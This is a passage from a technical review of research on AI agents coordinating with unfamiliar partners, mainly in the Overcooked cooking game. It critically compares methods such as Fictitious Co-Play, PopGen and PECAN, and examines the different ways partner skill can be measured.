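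Another possibility is that the single policy fell behind because it had too little training, rather than because it was stuck. In the paper's Overcooked experiments, each best response trained for 40 million steps, so three specialists would have had three times as much training in total as the single policy. If that budget stayed the same as the pool grew from 5 partners to 75, the single policy's training with each partner fell from 8 million steps to about half a million.

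The problem also looks less severe in those experiments than in the signalling game. In Counter Circuit, the researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested with 25 others. The single best response kept improving as the pool grew, though the specialists improved more.

### Which agents had a memory

The claim about static generalists concerns two well-known methods, Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy training, whose original agents differed in whether they had memory. The Fictitious Co-Play agent of Strouse and colleagues had a recurrent network and received its own previous action and reward as inputs, so it had the means to adapt to its partner. Zhao and colleagues list only convolutional layers, which process the image of the kitchen, and ordinary hidden layers for their Maximum Entropy agent. An agent with that network is static however well it is trained, so its failures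 cannot show that training on the average discourages the use of memory.

Even so, Zhao's agent behaved differently with different partners. In Coordination Ring, it went clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood. In Asymmetric Advantages, it usually filled the pot but delivered the soup itself when its partner was busy. It could do this without memory because the current state includes the partner's position.

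Evidence that the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its memory is harder to find. Strouse and colleagues report that it used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, whereas agents trained by the other methods strongly preferred one. They call a fixed preference for one pot non-adaptive. But an agent could use both pots equally with every partner without adapting to any of them. A better test is whether the agent changes its behaviour when its partner changes.

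Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *PopGen*. They trained a single recurrent policy, with no partner label, for average return, drawing difficult partners more often. They then paired it with hand-written partners that each did only part of the work. In their version of Overcooked, a cook must start the pot after filling it, and the team earns points for completing each subtask, so the rewards are not comparable with soup scores elsewhere. The table gives the agent's average number of actions per episode with three of the partners.

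| What the partner does | Onions the agent put in the pot | Pots it started | Dishes it fetched | Soups it served | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the pot and starts it | 0.23 | 0.22 | 10.62 | 8.14 | 341 |
| Only fills the pot | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2.34 | 0.72 | 36 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 5.18 | 4.85 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 53 |

The agent served soup when paired with a partner that cooked, and cooked when paired with one that served. A common best response can therefore change roles without an explicit partner variable, which rules out the strong form of the claim that it is a static generalist.

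Its adaptation was coarse, though. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the agent needed to start the pot and then serve. Its behaviour with the other partners shows that it could do both jobs, but it started a pot less than once per episode and the team earned little. The experiment also does not show whether the agent relied on its memory, since a full pot or a partner carrying a dish is visible in the current state. Comparing the agent with the same network without its recurrent layer would settle that.

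### How badly a common best response does with strangers

Whether a common best response does badly depends on what it is compared with. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, scored higher with unfamiliar partners than every alternative they tried, including an agent trained with a model of human play. It also delivered the most soups with people, who preferred it to the other agents. Its scores are low only compared with what an agent could score if it knew exactly who its partner was.

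An agent that does well on average can still cooperate poorly with some partners. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by changing the training objective. Its method repeatedly identifies the strategies that the current agent cooperates with poorly and trains a new agent with more weight on them, but it does not give the agent a partner variable. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the resulting agent to those from earlier methods.

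The tests in *PopGen* show the same weakness. In Overcooked, Teiletche's version of Fictitious Co-Play averaged 41 points over four unfamiliar partners but scored zero with its worst partner in all five runs. The cause was its training population, whose self-play partners spent most of their time fetching onions and filling the pot. None served soup when paired with a copy of itself. Training therefore gave the agent little incentive to learn to fill the pot, and it put no onions in the pot with any of the four test partners. A partner variable trained on that population would have had almost no variation to capture.

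The original kitchens may not test adaptation severely enough, so Gessler and colleagues added kitchens in which no fixed policy can succeed with strangers. In one type, only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. The cooks have no agreed way to communicate it, but they learn whether each delivery was correct. A good pair would work out a code by trial and error during the game, much as Bob can in the signalling game.

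Fictitious Co-Play agents with recurrent networks averaged 6 points with strangers in the simpler of these kitchens and 23 in the wider one. Those were the best results of the four methods tested, but self-play pairs that had trained together scored 145 and 194. Giving agents memory and training them to maximize their average score across partners was clearly not enough for them to coordinate well with strangers here.

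However, the test was unusually hard for this method. In cross-play, the researchers paired two Fictitious Co-Play agents that had each learned to follow a partner with a settled strategy, so neither supplied the settled strategy that the other had learned to follow. The researchers acknowledge that even pairing an agent with its own copy may be unlike its training, and that their partner population was fairly small. Pairing the agent with unfamiliar self-play partners would show more directly whether it can learn a new partner's code.

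### More varied training as the rival remedy

If a common best response fails because its partners were too alike, the designer can make the partners more varied and leave the agent's network unchanged. Strouse and colleagues provided early evidence for this by training an agent with only the final version of each of the 32 partners, leaving out the unfinished checkpoints. They also tested partners with different network designs. The table shows average soup deliveries per episode.

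| Test partner | Full population | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the unfinished checkpoints more than halved deliveries with the human proxy. The agent trained without them also did significantly worse with real people. It did worse with untrained partners too, which is less surprising because the full population contained similar ones. Practice with partners at different stages of training thus greatly improved the agent's performance, although it received no labels for their skill.

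The number of partners mattered less than their variety. With checkpoints included, agents trained with partners from 4 training runs made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. Using 32 runs raised this to 10.6, and 128 runs raised it only to 10.8. The 4 runs with checkpoints provided only 12 partners, but agents trained with them did much better than agents trained with 32 fully trained partners.

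More recent methods generate the variety deliberately. According to Ni and colleagues, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang et al., 2024) trains a generative model that can simulate an unlimited number of partners, so the population no longer has a fixed size.

*PopGen* generates partners from descriptions in ordinary language. A language model proposes many ways to play the game, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, then selects the best and writes each as a short program. A second model checks whether each program's behaviour in play matches its description, and a third suggests corrections. The final programs are the training partners.

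The most informative comparison is with Teiletche and colleagues' own version of Maximum Entropy training. Both agents had the same recurrent network, amount of training, number of training partners (four) and rule for drawing difficult partners more often. They differed only in how their training partners were produced. With the four unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, the agent trained with generated programs averaged 121 points and the Maximum Entropy agent averaged 34.

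Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 59 and 38. CoMeDi, which trains new partners to be incompatible with the existing ones, averaged 86 and did better than *PopGen* with the two partners that only served soup. All the test partners were simple programs, which may favour an agent that trained with programs, and the study did not include people.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct behaviours in a training pool of eight, so a pool with one behaviour held eight copies of it. With one or two behaviours, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose, reaching an average of up to 39. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, after which the gains levelled off. Over this small range, more variety made a single policy better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners, and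 it showed no sign of becoming the static generalist that Ni's explanation predicts for large pools.

These results do not show that a partner variable is unnecessary. Ni's group changed how the agent used a fixed training pool, whereas Teiletche's group changed the pool and kept the network fixed. Only an experiment that varies both could show whether combining the two changes helps more than either one alone.

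*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2026) creates partners while the ego agent is training, instead of using a ready-made population, and chooses among them by how much the agent can learn from playing with each. Its method outperformed methods with and without partner populations in three test settings, including Overcooked. People earned higher scores with its agents than with agents from existing methods, and rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating. Choosing better training partners can therefore make an agent seem more adaptive to the people who play with it.

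Variety can also come from the environment, as in Cross-Environment Cooperation, Jha and colleagues' method of training one self-play agent across many kitchens. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach in a small foraging game where two agents score only if they both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new places. The Cross-Environment agent coped with the move but did worse with a new partner. Training in many environments had taught it the general task, but it still relied on conventions that only copies of itself shared.

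Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained a population of partners across many environments, then trained a single recurrent agent with that population across the same range of environments. When both the partners and the goal locations were new, this agent scored about twice as high as the Cross-Environment agent.

It also scored highest with the people in the Overcooked study, who rated it the most adaptive, even though it had never trained in the study's two kitchens. One of the methods it beat, PACE, had trained in those kitchens and rewards the agent for identifying its partner. In this comparison, varied training helped more than that reward.

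Variety may not have been the only reason. Jha's group had already tried combining varied partners with varied environments, but did not get good results with standard networks. Zhang's group added a second training task, predicting the next state of the game from the history so far and the agent's own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so the agent's network has to predict that action to do the task well. Cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang's group removed this task.

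## Conditioning on an estimated skill level

In PECAN, which Lou and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent estimates whether its partner is a poor, average or good player and adjusts its play to suit. The method also changes the partners the agent trains with, so its results depend on both the skill estimate and the change in training partners.

### One response for each level

Lou and colleagues wanted something between a single response for everyone and a separate response to each member of the population, which would be of little use with a stranger. They group partners by skill and train the agent to do well on average within each group. They call the result a level-based common best response. If $G_k$ is the group of partners at level $k$, the policy for that level is

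$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim G_k}\big[J(\pi, p)\big]$$

where the expectation averages over the partners in the group. One network plays all of these policies, with the level as an extra input.

Knowing a partner's level is worth something between nothing and the full value of knowing the partner. With $P(k)$ as the probability of meeting a partner at level $k$,

$$\sum_{p} P(p)\max_{\pi} J(\pi,p) \;\ge\; \sum_{k} P(k)\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim G_k}\big[J(\pi,p)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\sum_{p} P(p)\,J(\pi,p)$$

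The first inequality holds because an agent that knows its exact partner can choose to use only the partner's level. The second holds because an agent that knows the level can ignore it. The level is as useful as the partner's full identity if equally skilled partners all require the same response, and it becomes less useful the more the best response varies among them.

### Mixing partners within a group

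PECAN starts from a population trained with the Maximum Entropy method. It takes an initial, a middle and a final checkpoint from each of five self-play runs, giving 15 policies. The initial checkpoints form the low group, the middle ones the medium group and the final ones the high group. A fourth group contains only a copy of the ego agent, so that the ego agent also stays good at playing with itself.

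The ego agent mostly trains with blends of these policies. For each training iteration, the method picks a group $G$ and gives each policy $\pi^i$ in it a random weight $\omega_i$. The partner then acts according to the weighted average:

$$\pi_p(\cdot \mid s) = \sum_{\pi^i \in G} \omega_i\, \pi^i(\cdot \mid s), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Suppose a group has two policies, and at a fork one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. Blending them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives a partner that goes left with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. New weights give a new partner, so a few stored policies can produce any number of partners. Early in training, the ego agent mostly plays with unblended policies, which lets it learn the basics. After 50 iterations, the chance of an unblended partner has fallen to 10%.

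Blending cannot produce an action that none of the original policies would take. It probably adds least to the low group. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent at the start of learning gives almost all actions equal probability, and averaging five such policies produces another nearly random one.

Blending can also lower a partner's skill, because the policies are averaged at every step and the partner does not settle on one strategy for the episode. For example, one expert in Coordination Ring might always walk clockwise and another always anticlockwise. An equal blend of the two picks a direction at random at each step, and after 16 steps it will typically be only three or four squares from where it started, but PECAN would still label it a high-level partner.

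Lou and colleagues report that blends of policies from one group tend to keep that group's skill level. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which places similar action distributions close together on a two-dimensional map. Blends made within a group were more varied than blends of the whole population, and their positions reflected the skill level of the policies used to make them. Blends of the whole population tended to form two clusters. The plot shows only how similarly the blended partners act, so the partners' scores would have to be compared to tell whether blending preserved skill.

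PECAN chooses the group for each iteration using the same rank-based sampling as Zhao and colleagues, with the exponent $\beta$ set to 3. The four groups are ranked from 1 (easiest for the ego agent) to 4 (hardest), so their probabilities are proportional to $1^3$, $2^3$, $3^3$ and $4^3$, or 1, 8, 27 and 64. These add up to 100, so the hardest group supplies the partner in 64% of iterations and the easiest in 1%.

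The low-skill group is probably often the hardest, since nearly random partners contribute little. This could waste training in Forced Coordination, where such a partner limits the score whatever the ego agent does.

### How the encoder estimates the level

A second network, the context encoder, estimates the partner's level. To train it, the researchers generate many blended partners at each of the three levels, record episodes with them, and label each recording with the partner's group. The encoder receives one, two or three episodes played with the same partner and outputs a probability for each level. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

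$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in a batch (128), and $q_i$ is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct level for example $i$. The loss for one example is about 0.11 when $q_i$ is 0.9, 1.10 when $q_i$ is one third (an even guess), and 3.00 when $q_i$ is 0.05 (a confident mistake).

The encoder ignores the order of steps and episodes because it combines them by addition. It first converts each transition, the record of one time step, into a list of numbers. Self-attention layers then adjust each list based on the other steps in the episode. The encoder adds up the lists for each episode, processes each total, and adds up the results across episodes before it classifies the partner.

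Lou and colleagues chose this design because they consider the order of episodes irrelevant to a partner's level, and with it the network doesn't have to learn that from examples. However, the encoder cannot detect whether a partner is improving, because three episodes that go from bad to good give the same estimate as the same three in reverse.

Once the encoder is trained, the ego agent learns a policy $\pi_{\text{ego}}(a \mid s, \hat{c})$ that chooses actions based on the current state and the estimated skill level $\hat{c}$. The encoder makes a new estimate at the start of each episode from earlier play with the same partner, and the estimate stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy is therefore fixed within an episode, and the estimate is the only information it keeps about the partner's past behaviour. The method in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*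 instead lets the agent switch between learned modes of play during an episode, without a skill label.

### Scores with a human proxy

The main test paired PECAN with a human proxy in the five standard kitchens. Lou and colleagues trained PECAN and a Maximum Entropy agent four times each, with different seeds and the same population size. PECAN had the highest average score in every kitchen. Its lead was small in Cramped Room and largest in Asymmetric Advantages, where the best score by PECAN agents was 26.8% above the baselines. The average lead there may have been smaller.

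Lou and colleagues think PECAN's lead was small in Cramped Room because that kitchen requires less coordination. But when Gessler and colleagues paired separately trained self-play agents in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the agents did about as well as they did with their own training partners. Clashing conventions are therefore unlikely to explain why PECAN gained so much more in Asymmetric Advantages. A difference in skill might explain it, because Gessler's agents were all fully trained, whereas a human proxy is a weaker player. PECAN's agent may also have learned a better general routine for Asymmetric Advantages.

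The comparison with the other baselines is less reliable because Lou's group took the scores for self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and two other methods from Zhao's paper instead of training those agents again. Zhao's version of Fictitious Co-Play used 10 training runs, whereas Strouse and colleagues used 32. Zhao's group found that the method did better with 10 runs than with 5, so the copied score may understate what it can do.

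The Maximum Entropy agent is the only baseline that Lou's group trained, and it too may have been weaker than it could have been. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* reports substantially higher scores for its own version of the agent than Zhao's group had reported with the same human proxies. That version used a pool of 36 partners instead of 15, which may account for some of the improvement.

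### What each component contributed

Lou and colleagues also tested PECAN without each of its two components. Removing the blended partners lowered the average score by 18.1 points, and removing the encoder lowered it by 14.4. These drops appear to be relative to the full method, although the wording could also mean they are relative to the Maximum Entropy agent. Each drop is smaller than the number of points earned for one soup per episode.

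More surprisingly, both reduced versions did about as well as the Maximum Entropy agent or worse. Without blending, PECAN chooses its partners the same way the Maximum Entropy method does, so this version is close to a Maximum Entropy agent with a skill estimate added, and the estimate brought no improvement. Blended partners also brought no improvement when the agent had no estimate of their skill level.

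Lou and colleagues conclude that both components are effective, but in their results each helped only when combined with the other. An agent with a skill label but only five fixed partners per level may learn those partners' habits, which are little help with a new partner. An agent with blended partners but no label may struggle because its single static policy has to suit every skill level. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, and with four training runs per method, small differences may be due to chance.

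PECAN's policy keeps only the skill label from earlier play, so removing the encoder removes all of the agent's memory of its partner. This test therefore can't show whether the agent needs a skill label or just some memory of its partner. A comparison with a recurrent agent, trained with blended partners and given access to the same earlier episodes, would have shown whether the label is better than an unlabelled memory.

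### Feeding the agent the wrong level

To check that the policy uses the estimate, the researchers replaced it with false labels in Asymmetric Advantages. The score with the human proxy fell clearly when the agent received a random label, and much further when the label always indicated that the partner was a copy of the agent.

The second label, self-play, is an extreme test because the encoder can choose only low, medium or high. The result shows how badly the agent does when it treats a human proxy as a copy of itself, but not how much worse it would do if it mistook an average partner for a good one, which is a more likely error.

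Both tests show that the policy depends on its label and learned to play differently with different groups, but they do not show that skill is the best thing to infer. An agent that had learned to rely on labels for its partners' direction of travel would also do worse with wrong labels.

They also don't show that the encoder can distinguish between human partners. Each kitchen has only one human proxy, so the correct label may never change within a kitchen. An agent that always received the label "medium", for example, might do as well as one with an encoder. Testing the policy with partners of several skill levels, once using the encoder's estimates and once using each fixed label, would show how much the inference adds.

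Lou and colleagues do not report how often the encoder is right, which matters because following an inaccurate estimate can be worse than ignoring it.

### The label measures training, not skill

Lou and colleagues say the groups divide partners by self-play performance, but they assign each partner to a group by its stage of training. Partners at the same stage can differ in skill, since a run that learns quickly may be nearly expert by its middle checkpoint, while a slow one may still be delivering very little soup. Strouse and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the checkpoint that earned half the final reward as their middle checkpoint.

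Another drawback of the low group is that no person plays like an untrained network. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) also uses checkpoints to represent different skill levels, but it assumes that people have at least basic skill. Its partners are the checkpoints that reach 35%, 70% and 100% of the best checkpoint's reward.

PECAN's encoder can probably identify an untrained partner from its random play alone, which would be little evidence that it can estimate people's skill. People have no stage of training in this sense, so they have no correct label. The encoder can only match a person to the group whose recordings their play most resembles, and a slow but sensible beginner may not closely resemble any group. If the encoder rarely places people in the low group, its estimate for them is effectively a choice between two levels.

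### Playing with people

In the human study, fifteen people practised in a demonstration kitchen, then played eight one-minute rounds in each of the five kitchens. Each received 100 yuan, and the five best players received another 100. PECAN scored higher than the Maximum Entropy agent on average across the kitchens. The participants also rated PECAN as more adaptive and preferred it as a partner.

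The scores for the other methods again came from Zhao's paper, and Zhao's group had reused the self-play results from a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues. The comparison therefore sets Lou's 15 participants against online workers from that study. Zhao's group justified its reuse because the procedure was the same and each person had played with only one type of agent. Lou's participants compared two agents, so practice with one could have improved their play with the other. The direct comparison with the Maximum Entropy agent is more reliable.

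In one of two demonstrations meant to show that PECAN adapts to people, the researchers used Cramped Room, which has onions on both sides, and stood between the agent and the onions on the right. The Maximum Entropy agent stopped and waited until they moved. PECAN's agent turned round and fetched onions from the left.

The agent changed its plan in response to the current state, in which a cook was standing in its way. A new estimate of the person's skill cannot have caused the change, because the estimate stays fixed during an episode. The estimate may have selected a more flexible policy beforehand, but a static policy with no skill label could also learn to walk round an obstacle.

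Waiting in front of a blocked path also looks like a failure in an unfamiliar state. Gessler's group saw similar behaviour in Cramped Room when it tested agents trained by Carroll's group. When people left plates on several counters, some agents stood still in corners, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Blended partners may have given PECAN's agent more practice with people in awkward places.

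The other demonstration, in Asymmetric Advantages, recorded which pots the agent collected soup from. The agent was close to the serving area, and its human partner was not. Pot 1 was one step nearer to the serving area than Pot 2.

| Agent | Share from Pot 1 | Share from Pot 2 | Soups served by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECAN | 57.1% | 42.9% | 12.25 |
| Maximum Entropy | 88.9% | 11.1% | 6.75 |

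If the shares refer to soups served, PECAN's agent served about 7 soups from Pot 1 and 5.25 from Pot 2, against 6 and 0.75 for the other agent. Most of its advantage therefore came from Pot 2, which the other agent rarely used. The figures match totals of 49 and 27 soups over four rounds, so the sample may have been very small.

Using both pots helped, since people tend to fill both. But as with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, balanced pot use is not evidence of adaptation to the partner. Lou and colleagues do not report whether pot use changed with the partner or the label.

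### The first episode with a stranger

The encoder classifies a partner using at least one earlier episode with them, so PECAN cannot adjust to a new partner's skill in the first episode. This matters little for a household robot that will work with the same family for years, but it matters more for a driverless car, which may meet another car at a junction only once.

The human study could have measured how much the estimate helped. PECAN had no information about a new person's skill in the first round, but by the eighth it could have had data from seven earlier rounds. If the estimate explained PECAN's advantage over the Maximum Entropy agent, that advantage should have grown after the first round. The published averages combine all the rounds, so they cannot show whether it did.

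Slow inference can erase the benefit of conditioning on a partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) later tested PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner, in a setting where high scores depended on adapting quickly. PACE could not identify its partner in time and scored about the same as an ordinary best response to the population. PACE differs from PECAN, but an agent whose estimate changes only between episodes would face the same difficulty.

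### From skill to behaviour

Lou and colleagues said their next step was an agent that identifies a person's pattern of behaviour instead of their skill level. They expected this to be hard because the agent would have to learn to understand people from a population of artificial partners alone.

Later in 2023, *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, by Yan, Guo and colleagues, moved in that direction. Four of the team, including Lou, had also worked on PECAN. The method, E3T, predicts the partner's next action from the last five time steps and gives the policy that prediction instead of a skill label, so it can respond to a new partner within the first episode. With human proxies, E3T averaged 114.1 points across the five kitchens, compared with 89.7 for a Maximum Entropy agent.

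E3T also uses different training partners, so the prediction may not account for the whole gain. Yan's group did not include PECAN in their comparison, and neither did Zhang and colleagues in their 2026 comparison on the same kitchens. Neither study therefore directly tests whether predicting a partner's actions works better than estimating the partner's skill.

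## What skill level leaves out

A label such as "low", "medium" or "high" places every partner on a single scale. Researchers have built that scale in at least five ways, and the same partner can rank high on one and low on another.

### Five measures of skill

PECAN's levels record how far a partner's training has progressed. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for cooperating agents, uses the same measure. Its "semi-skilled apprentice chef" comes from the same population as its skilled chef, but from an earlier point in training.

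Skill can also mean speed, such as how long a cook takes to fill a pot. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) gave simulated partners human-like reaction times. In the game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. On average, a partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, waits another 60 to 80 for its key press to take effect, and then needs 120 to 150 to recover before it can act again. Each partner trains under its own delays, so a slow partner may still be fully trained.

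A third measure is how often a partner makes random errors. Some researchers model people as "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. A fourth measure is a list of capabilities, such as whether a cook can chop or carry a plate. The fifth is depth of reasoning, which may mean how many moves ahead a partner plans or how many layers of "I think that you think" it works through.

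Two invented cooks show how these measures can disagree.

| Measure | Cook A | Cook B |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Finished | Halfway |
| Time to fill a pot | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| Moves made at random | 1% | 10% |
| Capabilities | Cannot carry dishes | Can do every job |
| Moves planned ahead | 20 | 5 |

Cook A ranks higher on training, errors and planning, while Cook B ranks higher on speed and capabilities. An average over the five might put both at "medium". But Cook A needs the ego agent to serve every soup, and Cook B needs space for its stray moves and a plan that gets results within five steps.

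### Equally skilled partners who need different responses

Even a perfect measure of skill can be useless if equally skilled partners follow different conventions. In the earlier example, half the partners were skilled, and sharing the work with them earned 10. Suppose that half of the skilled partners walk clockwise and half walk anticlockwise. The ego agent must also pick a direction to share the work, and sharing with a skilled partner earns 10 if their directions match and 0 if they don't. The other rewards stay the same. Sharing with an unskilled partner earns 2, and working alone earns 6 with a skilled partner and 5 with an unskilled one.

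An agent that knows its partner is skilled, but not which way the partner walks, expects $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 5$ from sharing, which is less than the 6 from working alone. It should also work alone with unskilled partners, so learning the partner's skill never changes what it does.

| What the agent knows | Best strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always work alone | 5.5 |
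| Skill | Always work alone | 5.5 |
| Which way the partner walks if it is skilled | Always share, in that direction | 6 |
| Skill and direction | Share with skilled partners, in their direction; otherwise work alone | 7.5 |

Knowing only the partner's skill is worth nothing, knowing only the direction is worth 0.5, and knowing both is worth 2. An experiment that added only a skill label would therefore show no benefit, and its designers might wrongly conclude that skill doesn't matter.

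Over a longer partnership, the skill label regains some value because the agent can use it to decide when to look for a direction. Suppose the pair plays ten rounds, and one round of sharing reveals both the partner's skill and its direction. An agent that remembers past rounds and starts by sharing averages 3.5 in the first round and 7.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 71. If it knows the partner's skill from the start, it can avoid wasting the first round on sharing with unskilled partners, which raises the average total to 72.5. Knowing both skill and direction from the start would raise it to 75.

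*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) provides a general test for what an agent needs to know, and calls two partners strategically equivalent if they have exactly the same set of best responses. A driver needs to know which side of the road other cars use, but not where they are going. Clockwise and anticlockwise experts are not strategically equivalent, so an agent needs to know more than that its partner is an expert.

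The test does not account for the team's score, which can rise with a better partner even when the best response stays the same. Lauffer et al. also define a finer relation that requires equal scores.

Their results also imply that the clockwise example applies to the real game only when the agent has to commit to a direction before it can see the partner's choice, or when the partner is too rigid to adjust. They analysed a short version of Coordination Ring, with 11 time steps and a reward for putting an onion and a tomato in the same pot. They considered only partners that play optimally from every position, including positions that follow a mistake. All of these partners were equivalent, whichever way they walked round the island, because the ego agent could watch them and respond.

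In another of their small kitchens, one cook had to put an onion in the pot exactly one step after the other put in a tomato. When the cooks could see each other, there were two classes of partner, depending on who took which vegetable. When the pot blocked their view, there were six, because the cooks also had to agree in advance on one of three possible times.

### How far ahead a partner can plan

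In *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Jin, Hong and colleagues (2023) treat skill as search depth, the number of moves ahead a player can examine. Their players know the same rules and share a reward, so an expert and a novice differ only in search depth.

An expert can predict a novice's moves by stopping its own search early. A novice cannot simulate an expert, so it assumes that a stronger partner searches only as deeply as the novice does. After each move, the observer compares the move with the best moves at every depth it can simulate. In the version without noise, the observer sets its belief in a depth to zero if the move was not among the best at that depth. Otherwise, it divides that belief by the number of best moves at that depth.

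For example, suppose the observer initially considers depths of 2, 4 and 6 equally likely. The partner then makes a move that is one of two best moves at depth 2, the only best move at depth 4, and a poor one at depth 6. The observer's beliefs are now in the ratio ½ to 1 to 0, or probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

Predicting the partner is difficult because both players may be adapting. The agent needs to know what the partner believes about the agent, what the partner thinks the agent believes, and so on without end. Jin's group avoids this regress with capability type structures, which are sets of beliefs arranged so that a stronger player can reproduce a weaker player's beliefs by deleting the entries for depths the weaker player cannot simulate. The group proved that this relationship holds after every update. With noisy observations, a softer version of the update preserves it approximately.

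The first tests of the method used two small games. In Wall of Fire, the players take turns moving one figure for 20 turns. Each step into the fire loses 2 points, and each coin on the far side earns 100. The expert looks 20 moves ahead and the novice only 2, too few to see the coins.

Two experts cross the fire and earn 1,490 points, while two novices stay where they are and earn 0. An expert that mistakes a novice for another expert keeps stepping into the fire while the novice keeps stepping back out, for a total of −20. An expert that infers the novice's depth tries once, learns that the novice will not follow, and ends with −2. The inference avoids most of the loss, but it does not get the novice to cross.

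In the second game, Narrow Tunnel, each player controls one figure. The best plan is for the blue player to let the red one through first, because red's coins are worth 30 each and blue's only 1. Two experts earn 90 this way. If an expert playing red insists on this plan with a novice playing blue, they block each other in the tunnel and earn nothing. An expert that infers its partner's depth gives way after one turn, and the pair earns 4, as two novices would.

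The gains were less certain in cooperative checkers, where an expert and a novice take turns choosing their team's moves. Several kinds of expert each teamed with a novice against a single opponent that searched as deeply as either the novice or the expert. The scores are wins minus losses, as a percentage of games.

| How the expert treats the novice's depth | Against a novice | Against an expert | Overall |
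|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it | 25.3 | −14.5 | 5.4 |
| Infers it | 26.0 | −21.2 | 2.4 |
| Treats all depths as equally likely throughout | 19.0 | −18.3 | 0.3 |
| Ignores it | 12.8 | −17.7 | −2.4 |

Allowing for a weaker partner improved the overall score by 2.7 points, and inferring the partner's depth added another 2.1. Against the stronger opponent, inference did worse than ignoring depth, which Jin and colleagues attribute to wrong predictions early in the game. However, each overall score comes from 1,200 games and has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

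Depth can also mean the number of layers of reasoning about the partner, and more layers are not always better. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with matching choices. An order-zero agent predicts that its partner will repeat the partner's last choice, so it switches. An order-one agent predicts that its partner will switch, so it stays. An order-two agent predicts that its partner will stay, so it switches.

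When each agent remembered only the previous round, pairs whose orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75, while pairs of the same order or two apart scored 0. A second-order agent therefore scored 75 with a first-order agent but 0 with a zero-order agent. In Overcooked, pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps to complete the task, while the other pairs took 84 to 100, with 100 counting as a failure.

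Mu and colleagues then built an agent that tracks which order best predicts its partner's actions and responds to that order's prediction. In the matching game, one version scored 70 or 75 with every fixed partner but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies adjusted at the same time. Another version, which chose an order at random, weighted by past accuracy, averaged 68 with a copy of itself.

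Reasoning depth mattered less when the researchers added a third option to the game and made the agents' choices more random. The third option makes the task easier because it gives each agent two ways to differ from its partner, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an easier task from the effect of random errors.

### Estimating a list of capabilities

A list of capabilities is more specific than a skill level because it says which jobs the partner can do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) presents a method for inferring such a list from completed tasks, called Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM).

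The method represents the partner as a capability vector, a list of ones and zeros. Each entry records whether the partner can do one specific thing, such as pick up objects in the kitchen. An attempt that requires a missing capability has no effect. After each task, the agent takes these steps:

1. It draws 500 possible capability vectors at random.
2. For each vector, a planner works out how the pair would have done the task if the partner had those capabilities.
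3. The agent compares each simulated sequence of states with what actually happened, and keeps the vectors whose simulations were close enough.
4. For each capability, it calculates the share of all the vectors kept so far that include it. If the share is above one half, it assumes that the partner has the capability.
5. It plans the next task for both players using this estimate, but carries out only its own part.

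Suppose the agent keeps 40 of the 500 vectors after the first task. If 36 of them let the partner pick things up in the kitchen, the share is 0.9, so the agent assumes the partner can do this. If only 10 let the partner put things down in the bedroom, the share is 0.25, so the agent assigns that job to itself.

This procedure is a form of approximate Bayesian computation, which counts simulations that resemble the observed behaviour instead of calculating that behaviour's probability. It needs no partner population or training with other partners, but the agent must know the goal, the reward and how the environment works. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. In the household experiment, each capability had an 80% chance of appearing in a vector. If a task never requires a capability, its estimated probability should stay near 80%, so the agent will keep assuming that the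 partner has it.

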